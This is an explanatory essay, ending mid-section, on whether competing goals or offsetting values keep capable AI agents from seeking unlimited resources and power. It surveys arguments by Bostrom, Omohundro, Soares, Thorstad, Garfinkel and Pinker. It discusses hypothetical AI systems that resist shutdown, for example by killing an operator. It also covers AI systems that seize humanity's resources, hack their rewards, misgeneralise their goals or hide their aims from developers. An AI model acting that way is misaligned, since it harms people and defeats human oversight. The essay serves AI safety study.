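# Do competing goals and offsetting values keep capable agents from seeking unlimited resources and power?

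## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will share many intermediate aims, because survival, money, energy and influence help with almost anything. In this literature, an agent is any person, organisation or machine that acts to achieve its goals. The claim matters most in discussions of advanced artificial intelligence, where it supports the worry that, even if nobody builds a machine to want power, one that plans well will find power useful for achieving a harmless goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) rejects the leading arguments for the strong form of the claim, but he too treats it as the usual basis for the concern that artificial agents might disempower humanity.

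The standard examples of agents that seek unlimited resources and power feature an agent with a single goal. People have many goals, some of which conflict, and most people also have values that discourage them from taking everything they could. Would competing goals or values like these keep a capable artificial agent from seeking resources and power without limit? Much of the disagreement comes from words with more than one meaning, so the terms need careful definition.

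### Goals, subgoals and convergence

A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, and a subgoal is something they want only because it helps towards a terminal goal. Many writers call these "final goals" and "instrumental goals". When someone drives to the supermarket for chocolate, eating the chocolate is the terminal goal and the drive is a subgoal. One test for a subgoal is whether the person drops it once it stops serving its purpose. As *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* notes, people do not usually make the trip if they know that the chocolate is gone.

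The usual statement of instrumental convergence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom held that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals the same, thinking better, having better technology, and acquiring resources. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. He thought this skill could be combined with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent agent need not be kind or wise.

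Most of these subgoals are forms of power in a broad sense, or ways of getting it. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a destroyed agent has no power to pursue anything. Resources, information and better thinking all add to what an agent can do.

The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, which Tarsney traces to Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It is an imaginary AI system whose only terminal goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. The system isn't hostile to people, but paperclips take matter and energy, and people use both, are made of matter, and might switch the system off. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia article on the thesis, describes three other imaginary agents alongside it: one that maximises diamonds, one that wants a single button to stay pressed for as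 long as possible, and one that wants a flourishing civilisation spread across galaxies. The four outcomes have almost nothing in common, but all four agents would have a use for more energy, and an observer who didn't know which agent was which could predict that they would gather it.

### What a drive leaves open

Bostrom built on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who called such subgoals drives and defined them in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The word can mislead, because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. Bostrom points out that filing a tax return helps with a great many human goals, but nobody would say that people have a psychological drive to file taxes. Likewise, the air passengers in Arbital's example buy tickets because they want to get somewhere, not because they want tickets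 for their own sake.

Omohundro's definition contains an exception but doesn't specify what could qualify for it. His later essay *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that wants only to win games against good players. If its operator keeps trying to unplug it, the robot has reason to stop the operator permanently, since its goal gives no negative weight to murder. To counter such behaviour, Omohundro proposed adding "prosocial terms" to what these systems want, along with laws and enforcement like those that restrain human sociopaths. So a drive can be opposed from inside the agent, by something else it cares about, or from outside, by other people's power to penalise the behaviour.

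The word "explicitly" is unclear. A ban on theft that a designer writes into a system counts as explicit, but it is harder to say whether a general concern for other people does, if the agent acquired it along with the rest of its outlook and nobody aimed it at theft in particular. Arbital describes convergence as a claim about the default or the majority of cases, and allows exceptions: if one particular oak tree is extremely valuable to you, you will not cut it down for wood, whatever most other possible agents would do. People therefore agree that something could counteract the drives, but disagree about how much it would take and how often capable agents would have it.

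### Utility, and the value of one more unit

An agent with more than one goal needs some way to choose between them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot that plays both chess and checkers and has to decide which to play each time it acts. Economists describe such choices with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose the robot's utility function gives three points for every chess win and one for every checkers win. The robot then prefers an afternoon with two chess wins, which scores six, to one with five checkers wins, which scores five. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the expected utility. For example, an even chance of six points or none has an expected utility of three.

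A utility function can cover any number of terminal goals, including goals that count against one another, so an agent that has one may or may not be single-minded. There is a separate dispute over whether capable agents must have a utility function at all. Omohundro argues that they will make their preferences consistent enough for a single function to describe them. Tarsney assumes a utility function in his own proofs, but he calls the assumption substantive and doubts the usual argument for it.

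The marginal value of resources is how much one more unit would advance an agent's aims. It usually falls as the agent gets more. A baker's first sack of flour in a week may determine whether the bakery can open, the tenth allows a few more loaves, and the hundredth goes stale. How far marginal value falls matters, because an agent may use whatever it can get even if each addition helps only a little. According to Arbital, an agent will want every available joule (a small unit of energy) if, for every plan it could adopt, there is a slightly better plan that uses one joule more.

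An aim is open-ended if more resources can always serve it better, and satiable if a finite amount can meet it in full. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online text on the dangers of superintelligence from If Anyone Builds It, discusses resources for open-ended preferences that are not "fundamentally satiable". Bostrom warns that the difference can be hard to see from the wording of a goal. His example is an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could test repeatedly whether they meet the specification, with each check adding a little certainty. Bostrom says the agent could keep acquiring resources without limit, provided that doing so had no relevant cost to it. Such a cost can be money, effort, or damage to something else the agent values.

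### Three ways for aims to conflict

The phrase "conflicting aims" covers three different situations, and a factory manager can be in any of them.

Suppose first that the manager has one terminal goal, to produce as many boxes of paperclips as she can. She needs sound machines, trained staff and a steady supply of steel, and these subgoals compete for her time and budget. If spending £10,000 on repairs would yield 500 extra boxes and spending it on training would yield 300, she spends it on repairs. As the machines improve, a further £10,000 of repairs yields less, and at some point training yields more. Omohundro (2013) calls this the resource balance principle. A system gains by moving resources between its parts until the marginal contribution of each part is the same. The manager's choices may be hard, but she can compare all her options by how many boxes they would yield, because boxes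 are all she ultimately wants.

Suppose she also has a second terminal goal. She wants the town's orchestra to thrive for its own sake, not because concerts sell paperclips. The factory and the orchestra compete for the same money, and she can no longer decide which gets it just by counting boxes. She has to decide how many boxes a concert is worth to her, or get by without deciding. Her goals conflict over how to divide the money she has, but neither gives her a reason to turn down more.

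The third situation involves an offsetting value, something an agent values that counts against acquiring resources or power. A family farms the field next to the factory. With a legal trick the manager could force them off and double her output, but she cares what becomes of them. If the extra output is worth ten points to her and the family's loss counts for minus thirty, seizing the field would leave her twenty points worse off by her own values, so she leaves it alone. The field is still just as useful for producing boxes, but taking it would now harm people she cares about.

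An offsetting value is normally a terminal goal too, so these situations overlap. A manager who cares about the family has at least two terminal goals. A manager who loves paperclips and music also has two, but neither is an offsetting value, so the competition between them is not enough reason to credit her with restraint. Offsetting values also differ in what they count against. Concern for the family counts against evicting them, but not against taking an empty field across the road. A distaste for ruling over other people would count against some kinds of power, however the manager gained them.

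Writers who think convergence is dangerous accept that an agent could have values of this sort. One reason Bostrom gives for why an all-powerful agent might leave some technology undeveloped is that a final value requires it to abstain. Arbital says that an agent might take only the minimum it needed if its utility function penalized its impact on the world and its goals could be satisfied with bounded effort in a bounded region. Arbital adds that most possible agents would not be like this, and that building one would take deliberate engineering.

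### Useful, pursued, and pursued without limit

People also confuse three claims about power. The weakest is that power would be useful to the agent. A stronger one is that the agent will pursue some power. The strongest is that it will pursue power without limit. The weaker claims don't imply the stronger ones. For example, a larger line of credit would help the factory manager with nearly any plan she might have, but she may not apply for one, and even if she does, it doesn't follow that she will try to take over the country's banks.

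In his 2012 formulation, Bostrom claims that certain subgoals are useful and infers that agents will tend to pursue them. That inference can fail even for an agent with no scruples, if another option serves it better. In Arbital's example, buying a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco is more useful for getting there than doing nothing, but someone else is selling a ticket for $400. For very general subgoals such as acquiring resources, the better alternative is unlikely to be acquiring none, according to Arbital. An agent with other terminal goals has a further reason to hesitate, because the most effective means to one goal may damage another.

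The claim that agents will pursue resources without limit requires further assumptions. Bostrom makes this claim for an extremely wide range of final goals, but he has in mind a superintelligence with no serious rivals and the technology to expand through space using few resources. He says that agents without such technology may often find further expansion not worth the resources it takes, and that the same may hold for agents that compete with others of similar strength.

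Thorstad separates the claims into Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The last requires that the pursuit would permanently disempower humanity, not that it be unlimited. The difference matters in practice because an agent could take everything people have while using far less than all the energy it could reach.

### Four views

There are four main views on how having several goals, or values that restrain it, affects an agent's pursuit of power. The first is that each additional goal creates more uses for resources, so an agent with many goals will want at least as many resources as an agent with one. The second, held by Thorstad and other skeptics, is that a capable agent can find power useful and still decline to take it because it gives more weight to other things it values. The third is that an agent cannot push any one subgoal to the extreme without undermining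 others that its plans depend on. The fourth is that an agent with no single ranking of its goals will often lack a decisive reason to make the sacrifices needed to gain more power.

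## The view that more goals mean more demand for resources

According to the first view, each new terminal goal gives an artificial agent another use for energy, computing power and influence, so a complicated set of goals does nothing to stop it from taking whatever it can reach. In the same way, someone who sails and then takes up photography usually wants more money, to pay for lenses as well as boats. The case draws on decision theory, Omohundro's work on self-improving systems, and arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligent AI.

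### Writing many goals as one

Defenders of the first view can argue that the number of goals matters less than it seems, because under certain conditions an agent with a thousand terminal goals still maximises a single quantity. They can use this to reply to the objection that no mind as capable as the paperclip maximiser would care about only one thing.

The conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who studied in the 1940s how an agent should rank gambles. A gamble here is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. In the modern version there are four conditions, or axioms:

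- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or judges them equally good.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, provided that it gets the same thing in the other 70% of cases (and likewise for any other probability above zero).

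Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet these axioms chooses as if it had a utility function and maximised expected utility. The scale of that function is arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding five to each leaves the agent's choices the same.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi applied this result to groups. He assumed that the preferences of each member of a society, and of the society itself, satisfy the axioms, and that the society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. He proved that the society's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the society also prefers one gamble to another whenever some member does and no member has the opposite preference, all the weights can be positive. The proof doesn't depend on the members being people, so an agent's terminal goals can take their place.

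Omohundro's robot that plays both chess and checkers shows why an agent with two aims should combine their scores by adding them. Suppose each afternoon gets a score from 0 to 1 on each aim. An afternoon of only chess scores 1 for chess and 0 for checkers, and an afternoon of only checkers scores the reverse. Tossing a coin between them gives each aim an expected score of 0.5. A mixed afternoon that is certain to score 0.5 on each aim is just as good as the coin toss for both, so the robot must rank the two options equally. The coin toss is worth the average of the two one-game afternoons, so the mixed afternoon must be worth that average too. A robot that multiplied the scores would break this rule, because it would value each one-game afternoon at 0 and the mixed one at 0.25. The robot may still divide its time evenly if each extra hour of a game adds less to that game's score, but it cannot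 give balance any extra value of its own.

Harsanyi's theorem therefore answers the objection that only a single-minded agent could be a maximiser. But it assumes a complete overall ranking, which an agent with many goals may not have. A separate view starts from that possibility. The theorem also doesn't imply that the sum goes up whenever the agent gets more resources, because one of the goals in the sum can be an offsetting value. For example, the factory manager still has her reason to leave the family's field alone when her goals are written as one function.

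### Why a system might merge its goals

Omohundro argues that capable systems would arrive at a single ranking even if they began without one. In the abstract of *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claims that self-improvement makes systems converge on the kind of agent von Neumann described in his work on economics. A system that can redesign itself will look for changes that help it achieve its goals, and Omohundro counts any irrationality in its choices as an opportunity for such a change. He expects these systems to model themselves and make their utility functions explicit.

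Unresolved conflict between goals wastes resources that all the goals could have used. If the robot has no fixed exchange rate between its two games, it might give up four checkers wins for one more chess win on Monday, then give up one chess win for two more checkers wins on Tuesday. It would end up with no more chess wins and two fewer checkers wins, a bad result however much it cares about either game. If it had consistently treated a chess win as worth three checkers wins, it would have refused both trades. Anyone who noticed the inconsistency could also gain by repeatedly offering the robot such trades. A slide in *Minds Making Minds* (2011), a talk from Omohundro's organisation Self-Aware Systems, makes the general point that "Irrational agents are exploitable."

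This argument gives an agent good reason to stop making trades that leave all its goals worse off. It is a weaker reason to expect a complete ranking, because the agent can avoid such losses in other ways, such as refusing any trade that would reverse an earlier one. The argument also doesn't determine how much weight each goal should get.

Omohundro's reasoning also supports the view that offsetting values can restrain an agent. In his 2013 essay, he expects his chess robot to resist anyone who tries to make it value checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. By the same reasoning, an agent that already cares about a farming family would resist losing that concern, because it would foresee that the family would suffer. A system that clarifies its goals would therefore keep its offsetting values as well as its ambitions. It could also acquire new ones. Omohundro suggests that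 a criminal system might accept law-abiding terms in its utility function to avoid incarceration.

### What another unit of resources is worth

A small calculation shows, at a basic level, how the number of goals affects the demand for resources of an agent that has merged its goals. Suppose each goal yields ln(1 + x) points when the agent devotes x units of resources to it. The natural logarithm, ln, rises without limit but more and more slowly, so extra resources always add points, but each unit adds fewer than the last. The first unit is worth 0.69 points and the tenth about 0.10.

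If the agent has 10 units to spend and only one goal, that goal gets all 10, and further resources are worth 1/11, or about 0.09 points per unit. With two goals, the agent does best by giving each 5 units, in line with the resource balance principle, and further resources are worth 1/6, or about 0.17. With ten goals, each gets one unit, and further resources are worth 0.5. These rates apply when the agent has exactly 10 units. A whole extra unit adds slightly less, for example 0.49 points with ten goals.

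| Terminal goals | Units for each goal | Total points | Value of further resources, per unit | Holdings at which this value falls to 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.40 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.58 | 0.17 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 6.93 | 0.50 | 100 |

The last column shows that an agent with ten goals has to acquire 100 units before more resources matter as little to it as they do to the one-goal agent with 10 units.

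The table's comparison depends on the scale of each agent's utility function, which is arbitrary. The table counts each added goal at full weight. If the ten goals had a weight of one tenth each, further resources would be worth only 0.05 points per unit to the ten-goal agent, less than to the agent with one goal. Choices between gambles don't depend on the scale, so they give a fairer comparison. If each agent were offered a gamble that would either double its 10 units or take them all away, the agent with one goal would accept only if its chance of winning were above about 79%. The threshold would be 75% with two goals and 63% with ten. So in this example, the agent with more goals is willing to risk more to get more.

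The result depends on the goals being separate, equally important and equally dependent on resources. Even then, the value of an extra unit affects behaviour only when acquiring it has some downside for the agent. Otherwise, all three agents take every unit they can get, whether a unit is worth 0.05 points or 0.5.

### One open-ended aim is enough

Many goals, unlike the ones in the table, can be met in full. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the desire for oxygen in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air to breathe don't stockpile canisters. The desire to make the world better has no such stopping point, so no amount of resources will satisfy someone who has both desires.

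An agent might have nineteen aims that need one unit of resources each and a twentieth that can always use more. If it has 20 units, it can meet the first nineteen aims and have one unit left for the twentieth. If it has 1,000, it has 981 left. Once the nineteen are met, they no longer affect whether the agent wants more.

On this view, complicated goals make an agent more likely to seek unlimited resources. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them will be hard or impossible to satisfy fully. If each goal independently had a 5% chance of being open-ended in this way, an agent with 20 goals would have a 64% chance of having at least one open-ended goal, and an agent with 100 goals would have a chance above 99%. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because goals from the same training process may well be alike in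 this respect. If they are, having more goals would raise the risk by less than it would if they were independent.

Like Bostrom, they warn that a goal can seem satiable when it isn't. An AI that cared only about painting one car red might then build defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. An AI with something to protect until the end of time might gather matter in case distant aliens arrived millions of years from now. Even an AI that could be fully satisfied might first need the resources of a whole solar system, and it would start with Earth's.

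AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which examines the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival, accepts that many utility functions quickly lead to an interest in controlling everything. It makes exceptions for agents that are easily satisfied and agents that care only about the near future. One answer to the first exception is that developers would not settle for such agents. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* gives the example of an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. It argues that OpenAI would regard that AI as a failure and build another.

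That answer concerns what companies will keep building rather than what a given agent wants. It is somewhat plausible, since a company has little use for a system that abandons its tasks. But companies select for systems that work hard on their assigned tasks, and a system can do that without wanting resources for anything else.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give a reason to expect that satisfaction would not last. In *Can we just make it lazy?* they imagine a superintelligence that does whatever gets the job done and then stops. The easiest way to get the job done might be to build a second, harder-working AI, and the first would have no objection to doing so. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* they say that their argument about adding a satisfied preference to an unsatisfied one simplifies a deeper point. They believe that "push on reality in this direction" is a simpler and more stable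 basis for planning than "push a little, but not too much, and build nothing that pushes harder". They say this lesson keeps recurring in research on the problem. This claim is a prediction about how minds will develop, while the argument about adding preferences is close to a matter of logic, so the two need different kinds of support.

The argument from addition holds only if none of the agent's goals counts against acquiring resources. Under that condition, an agent with one open-ended goal will always prefer more, even if its other goals are satiable. If the agent also has an offsetting value, such as the factory manager's concern for the family, that conclusion no longer follows.

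It also matters which aim is open-ended. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses the same reasoning to reach a hopeful conclusion. It focuses on an AI that mostly wants to help but also has a drive to score well, which makes its safety work sloppy. Satisfying that drive directly might free the AI to concentrate on helping. The proposal is for systems that cannot yet plausibly disempower their developers.

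### A universe divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares modeled the claims about resources mathematically. They wanted to answer people who thought a powerful AI might ignore humanity and pursue its goals elsewhere.

Their universe consists of a finite number of regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the action changes the region's state. Some actions require resources and some produce them. The term covers energy and matter, and also technologies that make new actions possible. Resources from one region can be used in another, and this is the only way in which the regions affect each other. When the agent finally stops, it scores the state of each region and adds up the scores:

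U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

This has the same form as Harsanyi's sum, with a separate goal for each region. The agent always follows a plan with the highest possible total. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region gets the same score.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what such an agent does in a region to which it is indifferent. They call a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it ties up some resources for a while, gives them all back, and yields something extra, as building solar panels does. If the agent can get a cheap lunch using only resources that its best plan leaves idle, then at least one of its best plans includes taking it, though another equally good plan might leave the region alone. Their second theorem shows that if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.

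For example, suppose a town lies in a region the agent is indifferent to. The agent can score at most 100 in the rest of the universe without the town's resources, but it can score 115 with energy from solar panels on the town's land. All of its best plans then take resources from the town's region. The amount could be very small, because the theorem covers any action that yields new resources, even putting one solar panel on a roof.

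Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a toy model called the Bit Universe to show how far an agent could go in taking resources. Each region is a row of cells, each containing a 0, a 1 or an X. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. The agent can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. At the end it gets points for every 1, and a 1 is worth more in some regions than in others.

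If the 1s in a region are worth nothing to the agent, it burns every cell there, or all but one, as long as the other regions start with enough 0s to make the energy useful. The proof is that if two cells were left unburned and a 0 remained in a region the agent values, the agent could gain points by burning one of the two cells and using the energy to turn that 0 into a 1.

An agent that cares about a region acts differently there, but it does not stay away. If the 1s in a region are worth something, the agent turns some cells into 1s and burns others for energy, leaving at most one 0 at the end. Suppose the agent wants energy to make a 1 worth three points, and it can burn either an existing 1 worth one point or a 0 in a region where a 1 would be worth two. It burns the 0, even though it cares more about that region, because the 0 currently adds no points.

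The physicist Frank Tipler suggested that powerful AI agents would leave people alone because resources are so plentiful. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this would hold only if taking Earth's resources used up more than it yielded, which they find implausible. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and an average square metre holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with chimpanzees. People already have plenty of land, but they destroy chimpanzee habitat anyway because they can take more land without giving up what they have.

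The second hope is that trade would prevent conflict. In the model, the agent trades as long as trading brings in more resources than seizing them would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this incentive would protect people only if the machine were not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

### What it would take to leave a region alone

Their third theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. If the region's resources would add more to the agent's score elsewhere than the largest difference the region's own state could make to that score, every best plan still takes resources from the region. In the town example, the resources are worth 15 points elsewhere, so the agent takes them if the town's state can change its score by at most 10 points. If the town's state can change its score by up to 20 points, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will take them, though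 it might still do so if it wanted the town to be different.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent will leave a region alone only if its utility function strongly discourages acting on it. Their general model therefore allows for an offsetting value, if that value is strong enough. Their toy model, the Bit Universe, does not, because the agent gets points only for 1s, never for leaving a cell as it was, and no region can lower its score. They observe that the agent interferes with the region whatever its values are, but this is true only of the values that the toy model permits. If the agent instead lost three points for each cell it burned in the town's region, and a 1 were worth nothing there and at most two points anywhere else, it would burn none of the town's cells, since the energy from each could earn it at most two points.

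Some other forms of restraint are hard to express even in the general model. The agent scores only how each region ends up, so it objects to theft or coercion only if they leave a trace in the final state. It also never objects to having resources, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares reason that resources can only widen an agent's choices. That is reasonable for energy or steel, but a person who dislikes ruling over others may well refuse power that would widen her choices. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention different limitations. Real systems cannot search every possible plan, and the model gives no way to tell when a limited system would start to behave like the model's agent. The model also treats other agents only as parts of a region whose behaviour the main agent can predict.

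Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could leave people alone if it had a reason to. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they argue that an AI's small amount of concern for people would probably be the wrong kind, because its other preferences would distort it. People who want to conserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that cause agony, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them. A preference for giving free people what they want could also go wrong in many ways. The AI might separate people to stop them from killing one another, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

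These examples support the claim that concern for people is a narrow target, but not the claim that an agent with many goals will take everything. A value can be useless to humanity and still restrain the agent that has it. An AI devoted to nematodes might do nothing for people, but it would have a reason not to strip the soil where the worms live.

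## The view that a capable agent's other values outweigh power

An AI that cared about nematodes would have a reason not to strip the soil they live in, and most people's values likewise give them reasons not to take things they could use. Thorstad and other skeptics start from this point, but they disagree about whether an artificial agent would get such values from intelligence itself, from its engineers, or from training on human writing.

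### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad starts from an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. Aligned agents, roughly those with goals people would endorse, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all control, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

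Instrumental convergence supports two of these premises, because it gives misaligned agents a reason to seek power and makes it hard for designers to find a useful goal for which power has no value. Thorstad thinks that only a strong form of convergence can do this work, which is why he keeps his three claims about subgoals such as money and influence apart:

- Goal Realization: they would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
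- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad objects to Bostrom's step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit because the first claim is about goals and the second is about agents. An agent has several goals and may not be willing to serve one at the expense of the rest. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

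The condition that he could get away with it removes the police from the example, leaving only his own offsetting values to stop him. He admits to bending his scruples now and then, but says he wouldn't abandon them altogether, even for a large gain. An agent that disempowered humanity for the sake of power would have to be, in his words, "utterly unconcerned with the consequences".

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a stronger claim still, because it specifies how much power the agent will pursue. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, which is a mild form of pursuing money. Far fewer people would rob a bank. Almost nobody tries to gain permanent control over humanity, he argues, because people expect to fail and most of them find world domination unappealing anyway.

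Hardly anyone has ever had a good chance of taking over the world, so it is difficult to tell how much each reason contributes to people not trying. The human evidence is therefore stronger for bank robbery than for world domination. One clear case is enough to show that an agent can recognize something as useful and still not pursue it, but not how many capable agents would do the same.

### Two kinds of misalignment

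A defender of the risk argument can reply that Thorstad has decent values but a misaligned AI, by definition, may not. Thorstad calls this the argument from misalignment. Its premises are that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents and that misaligned agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

He objects that the two premises are both plausible only if "misaligned" means different things in them. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and it would be no surprise if developers released many systems with faults that small. But nobody would expect such a system to overthrow humanity to promote tea. If "misaligned" covers only agents that would do something so drastic, the second premise is easy to accept, but the first needs a lot of support.

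Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that might be severe enough. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent considers some forms of human disempowerment much less bad than it should. In rapid swamping, the agent values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the badness of disempowering people.

The factory manager from earlier can go wrong in both ways. She leaves the family's field alone because the extra output is worth ten points to her and the family's loss counts for minus thirty. If she underweighted the family, so that their loss counted for only minus five, she would take the field. She would also take it if their loss still counted for minus thirty but a new export contract made the extra output worth forty. This second case is swamping, because she cares about the family as much as before.

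Underweighting someone's loss doesn't always lead to harm. If the manager counted the family's loss as minus fifteen, half of what it should be, the manager would still refuse to evict them for ten points. Whether an agent's concern is too weak to prevent harm depends on what the agent stands to gain, and a very capable agent's gains could be enormous.

Writers on AI risk offer several explanations for how such agents might come about. One is that developers reward a system for something that only resembles what they want. Thorstad repeats an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives tumours to every living human so that it can test millions of compounds at once. A real but much simpler agent, which earned reward for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, learned to block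 its view by putting a bucket over its head.

Another explanation is that a system learns a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to pursue the keys themselves. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Developers might miss such faults in an advanced system, because its workings are hard to interpret and it could have an incentive to hide its aims.

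Thorstad accepts that all this can happen to some degree, but he doubts that it will scale up to catastrophic underweighting or rapid swamping, because modern systems don't receive their goals as bare formulas. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and said its aim would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm. He also expects goals to misgeneralise less as systems train on a broader range of situations.

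The conversation with GPT-4o is good evidence that a language model can recognise a bad interpretation of an instruction, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it could act on that interpretation. A system that understood morality but gave it no weight could produce the same answer. Thorstad argues more persuasively that no known example of misgeneralisation came close to the severity that the risk argument requires, and that many of them involved very simple systems. The behaviour of far more capable agents in 2026 is a better test of whether misgeneralisation stays well below that severity as systems become more capable.

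### Would anyone build such an agent?

Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a different reason to doubt that developers would end up with such agents. In an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he criticised predicting a technology's properties from how common they are among possible designs. Most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane include at least one open window, but it would be foolish to predict that manufacturers will build aeroplanes that way. Likewise, even if most possible goals would lead a powerful agent to do terrible things, the risk depends on which goals the development process tends to produce.

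Garfinkel expected that process to favour relatively benign systems, because developers give a system its goals and its abilities together. Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot with a reward for reducing dust. As the robot improves, it starts tearing up couches to get at the dust inside. The company would notice this long before the robot became superintelligent, and no sensible developer would continue the training. Developers who cannot make a system both capable and well behaved may have no system worth using.

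In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel also described the best objection to his own argument. Faults in a city plan are much harder to see than a torn couch, so developers might improve a city-planning AI's goals enough that it behaves like a sensible planner without being one, and they might not notice. He called this an "unhappy valley". He added that someone who wanted to cause destruction might build a narrow and dangerous system on purpose.

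Swamping is especially likely to escape notice in this way. If an auditor tested the factory manager only with offers worth ten or twenty points, she would turn down every one. The auditor would rightly conclude that she cared about the family, but would not learn that she would evict them for forty. Trial and error is better at catching an agent with no concern for people than one whose concern is real but can be outweighed by a large enough prize.

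### Intelligence and conflicting goals

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the ability to choose an action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence itself, not an add-on that engineers might forget to install. In a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he applies this to the paperclip maximiser. He says a system that pursued paperclips while "oblivious to every other goal", such as not turning people into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid". He adds that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and give it power.

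This is partly right, because an assistant that took every request literally and ignored everything else its user wanted would be a poor one, and developers would have commercial reasons to fix it. But the paperclip maximiser in Bostrom's example may know in great detail what people want and use that knowledge to predict how they will resist, while giving their wishes no weight when it chooses what to do.

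An agent can be good at balancing its goals without human welfare being one of them. A good burglar balances speed against silence, and the value of the silver against the difficulty of carrying it. He can do this brilliantly without considering the owner's distress.

Pinker's other main argument, that people who fear a takeover by a superintelligent machine confuse intelligence with motivation, helps to show why. In *We’re told to fear robots*, an excerpt from the book published in Popular Science, he writes that the scenario makes about as much sense as the worry that jet planes will one day swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles. He is more explicit in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and writes that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence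 itself". If he is right, intelligence cannot guarantee that an agent will have any particular goal, including a concern for people. Bostrom holds much the same view of intelligence and draws a pessimistic conclusion from it.

In the Edge piece, Pinker attributes the ambitions of despots to natural selection, which shaped certain circuits in one species of primate. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks machines will enjoy dominating others, but it doesn't address the claim that they would find power useful for other goals. Pinker's remaining argument is his prediction about what a sophisticated society would build, which was also at the centre of a public argument the following year.

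### Safeguards in the objective

In 2019 Pinker's fellow skeptics Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Facebook, and Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. It led to a long exchange on Facebook with Russell, Yoshua Bengio (another pioneer of neural networks) and others, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces.

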